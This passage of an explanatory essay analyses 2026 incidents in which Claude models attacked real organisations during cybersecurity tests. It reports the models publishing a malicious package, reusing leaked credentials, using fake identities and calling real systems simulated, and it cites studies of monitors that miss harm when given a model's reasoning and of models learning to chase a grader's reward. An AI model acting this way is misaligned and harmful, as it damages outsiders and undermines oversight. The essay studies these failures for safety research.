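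| Declared limits (Kim and colleagues) | No demonstrator loses more than its limit | A true limit for each of several varied demonstrators | Excludes the real goal without warning |

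## How is the question settled when an AI system does harm?

When an AI system does harm, investigators may know little about its goal, but they can return it to the moment before it acted, change one thing in front of it and see whether it acts differently. Nobody can run this test on a person. In 2026, investigators had several real attacks to study this way.

### Break-ins during a test

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models got into real organisations' computer systems without permission. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a target system and find hidden information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

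In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to open a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model mostly described the internet around it as a simulation.

The attack will look like a loss to an observer who assumes that Claude wants to finish its task without hurting outsiders. Mythos 5 may have believed that it was in a simulation, and made an error because of that false belief. Or it may have wanted to do harm, in which case it gave up nothing. A third possibility, between these two, is that it discounted evidence that it wasn't in a simulation because it was set on finishing the task. It sacrificed outsiders' safety for the flag if it cared about them and knew it was putting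 them at risk. If it didn't care, it sacrificed nothing, like the chairman who was indifferent to the environment.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) favoured the explanation that the models sincerely believed the internet was simulated, because they kept referring to it that way. The company withdrew this conclusion in September, writing that it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

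The three explanations predict different reactions to new evidence, at least roughly.

| Explanation | With more signs that the internet is real | After a plain statement that it is real |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief in a simulation | Attacks less often | Stops |
| Evidence discounted to finish the task | Attacks about as often | Stops, or looks for another way to finish |
| A wish to do harm | Attacks at least as often | Carries on |

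### What the replays showed

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real system. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the results of its commands, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies classified 79 per cent of the results as coming from real systems. During the attack, the model had clearly accepted such a sign in its reasoning in only three cases, about 1 per cent.

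This comparison doesn't rule out a sincere mistake, because the copies hadn't read the prompt that wrongly told the original it was offline. People also interpret a fire alarm differently when they know a drill is due.

The replays are stronger evidence. Researchers went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time with or without the added signs. That is hard to explain if the model was acting on a sincere belief that it was in a simulation.

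When the researchers instead added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22 per cent of these replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload it. A model trying to damage real systems would have had no reason to stop, unless it took the line as a sign that someone was watching.

The researchers also interrupted the record to ask Mythos 5 how likely it was that the target was real, and it answered 5 per cent. When they asked why it was proceeding at all, it lowered the figure to at most 1 or 2 per cent.

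That revision affects what an observer can infer about how much the model cared about outsiders. Suppose the model values finishing the exercise on a simulated target at G, and attacking a real target gains it nothing and does harm that it weighs at H. If it puts the chance that the target is real at 5 per cent, going ahead makes sense when 0.95G is more than 0.05H, so H must be less than 19 times G. At 1 per cent, H can be up to 99 times G. By lowering its estimate, the model made the same act look compatible with about five times as much concern for other people. An observer who accepts the estimate may mistake indifference for a miscalculation.

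Part of the explanation may be unrelated to what the model valued. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40 per cent if it had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity led it to continue. If a person had done this, Reason would probably have looked for a strong habit.

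### The same harm from different mistakes

The other models reached real targets through different mistakes. The test system shut down the target assigned to an internal research model, which then tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real. It wrongly decided it was in a replica and attacked a neighbouring system. Much later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

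That looks like an agent correcting a false belief, but the correction was partly luck. In replays from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If that chance were the same and independent for every ten actions, the model would have had a 43 per cent chance of stopping within a hundred, but if the same cause kept it going each time, it might never have stopped.

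The AI system's beliefs affected whether it stopped. It stopped every time researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, and never stopped when they replaced the company's name with a fictitious one. When they gave it permission to end an impossible task without a penalty, it gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to do harm.

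Claude Opus 4.7's target was a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. The model knew the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed how often the model engaged with the company's system (69 per cent of replays before and 67 after). A notice that access was not permitted lowered this to 23 per cent, and nearly all of that engagement was only reading. A firmer note from the operator lowered it to zero. As with the gardener, a correction works only if it addresses the agent's actual mistake.

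Opus 4.7's reasoning raised the question of permission in only 1.5 per cent of the replays that tested for this. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack, and whether that authorisation covered a real company's live system, it acknowledged every time that it had no such permission.

### Misaligned without concealment

Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned because the models showed biased reasoning and recklessness. They interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing, and they were willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Neither fault requires a hidden goal, and Anthropic found no aim beyond the assigned exercises and no attempt to hide what the models had done.

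Its finding about concealment concerns the models' actions, and it is less clear whether Mythos 5 was honest about its beliefs. The model admitted possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers to one set of questions, and in 27 per cent when the researchers described its answer as private. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into words also picked up signs that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where the written reasoning called it simulated. The tool can invent things, and Anthropic considers this evidence weak. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

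The charge of bias is convincing because the mistakes favoured carrying on, but an innocent process could produce the same pattern. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model may learn to assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure. That would be a false belief learned from experience, without a motive. Anthropic raises this possibility and says it couldn't identify a single root cause. Even so, a model that takes aggressive actions whenever it thinks nothing is real is dangerous if it can't reliably tell what is real.

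### What outsiders made of it

Outside commentators have disagreed about how much to blame the models. McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos just after the July disclosure, treats the incidents mainly as a failure of containment. Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) still emphasizes that the test environment misled the model. The initial prompt did mislead it, but that doesn't explain why Mythos 5 went ahead as often after writing that its target might be real.

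In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that people have lumped together incidents at several companies that involved different failures. He thinks the failure they shared was that nobody was monitoring the tests. His point is compatible with Anthropic's, since better monitoring could have limited the harm whatever the models were trying to do.

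A separate case shows why the finding of no concealment shouldn't be generalised. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes severe dishonesty, including the model's use of fake identities to submit malicious code. Such deception is hard to explain as carelessness, unless the model believed the people were part of the exercise.

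XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer Claude models behave better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested. In a simulated version of the exercise, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did harm only after stating that the environment was fake. Because they were right, the test can't show what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a fake one.

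METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has argued that investigations of such incidents should establish what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training produced them, according to The Decoder. It agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff, but doesn't appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. METR's October report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), can't replace those findings because it is based solely on Anthropic's own document.

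### How far to trust written reasoning

A model's written reasoning can show what it expected before it acted. Without that record, nobody could have known that Opus 4.7 thought its target was a real company, while Mythos 5 called its target simulated. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and models' answers to questions more than its other methods, mainly because researchers have the most experience with them, but it warns that models don't write down everything they think.

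A model's written reasoning can also mislead readers. After the incidents, Anthropic tested an automated monitor on the Mythos 5 record. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it was given the reasoning, and about 50 per cent when it was given only the actions. So as of late 2026, written reasoning is useful evidence of what a model might have believed, but investigators still need to test it against the model's behaviour.

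### Setting two aims against each other

The replays varied what a model knew about its surroundings, but researchers can also vary what it believes other people want. During reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it thinks the grader rewards. The two aims produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

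Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

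A model that follows the grader should break the promise more often in the first copy than in the second. A model that follows the leadership should do the opposite, and one that follows neither should behave the same way in both. Comparing the copies also removes much of the effect of any general reluctance to break promises.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

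| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A similar trend appeared with harmless choices of coding style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's preferences influenced the models more as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other and left out the grader, which suggests that the models weren't just becoming more responsive to everything in the documents. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, to cheat on tests increased the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

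The method assumes that the documents change the intended belief and little else. That wasn't quite true of the early version of o3, which broke its promise less often after either set of documents than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents' discussion of honesty made honesty more prominent to the model. The size of the trend also varied between tasks, and versions without safety training may behave quite differently from a released model.

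A model might also recognise the choice as a test and side with the users because it expects that to score well. The researchers put the preferences in training documents rather than in the prompt partly to reduce this risk.

Even a perfect result wouldn't show why the model follows the grader. It may want approval for its own sake, or it may follow the grader now to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further training that would change that goal. The definition deliberately covers both motives. Only the second could involve a sacrifice, and the experiment can't show which motive the model has.

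### Consistent failures and scattered ones

Investigators can also run a model many times on the same task and see whether it fails in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

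Suppose a café needs 100 loaves a day and tries three ordering programs. The first always orders 110. The second orders 90 on half the days and 110 on the others, and the third alternates between 104 and 116.

| Orders | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 90 or 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 104 or 116 | 100 | 36 | 136 | 26% |

The researchers used related measures for multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. In one family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest,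 but the second trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of very capable AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They tested models from 2025, and the later incidents are a reason for caution about that conclusion. In four separate runs, Opus 4.7 searched for a long time, mistook the same real company for the fictional one, and attacked it.

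That failure was a consistent mistake. The program that always orders 110 loaves may give more weight to running out than the café does, or it may miscount the customers. Its bias is 10 either way. Repeated cuts to the lilac likewise fit both a false belief and a taste for the view. In a real example, Anthropic replayed the internal research model's deliberation, and the model wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation 75 per cent of the time. If that answer scores 1, the right answer scores 0, and the remaining replays are counted as right, the squared bias is 0.5625 and the variance is 0.1875. Bias makes up three-quarters of the error, although the model was mistaken about a fact of its surroundings.

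Scatter also does not show that a failure was accidental. If each outcome is either right or wrong, incoherence calculated this way is always 1 minus the failure rate. A model that deliberately sabotaged one run in five, chosen at random, would have an incoherence of 80 per cent. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs in the AISI tests, which would give 79 per cent if the runs all posed the same task. The café's second program might also be varying its orders deliberately to find out how many loaves it can sell.
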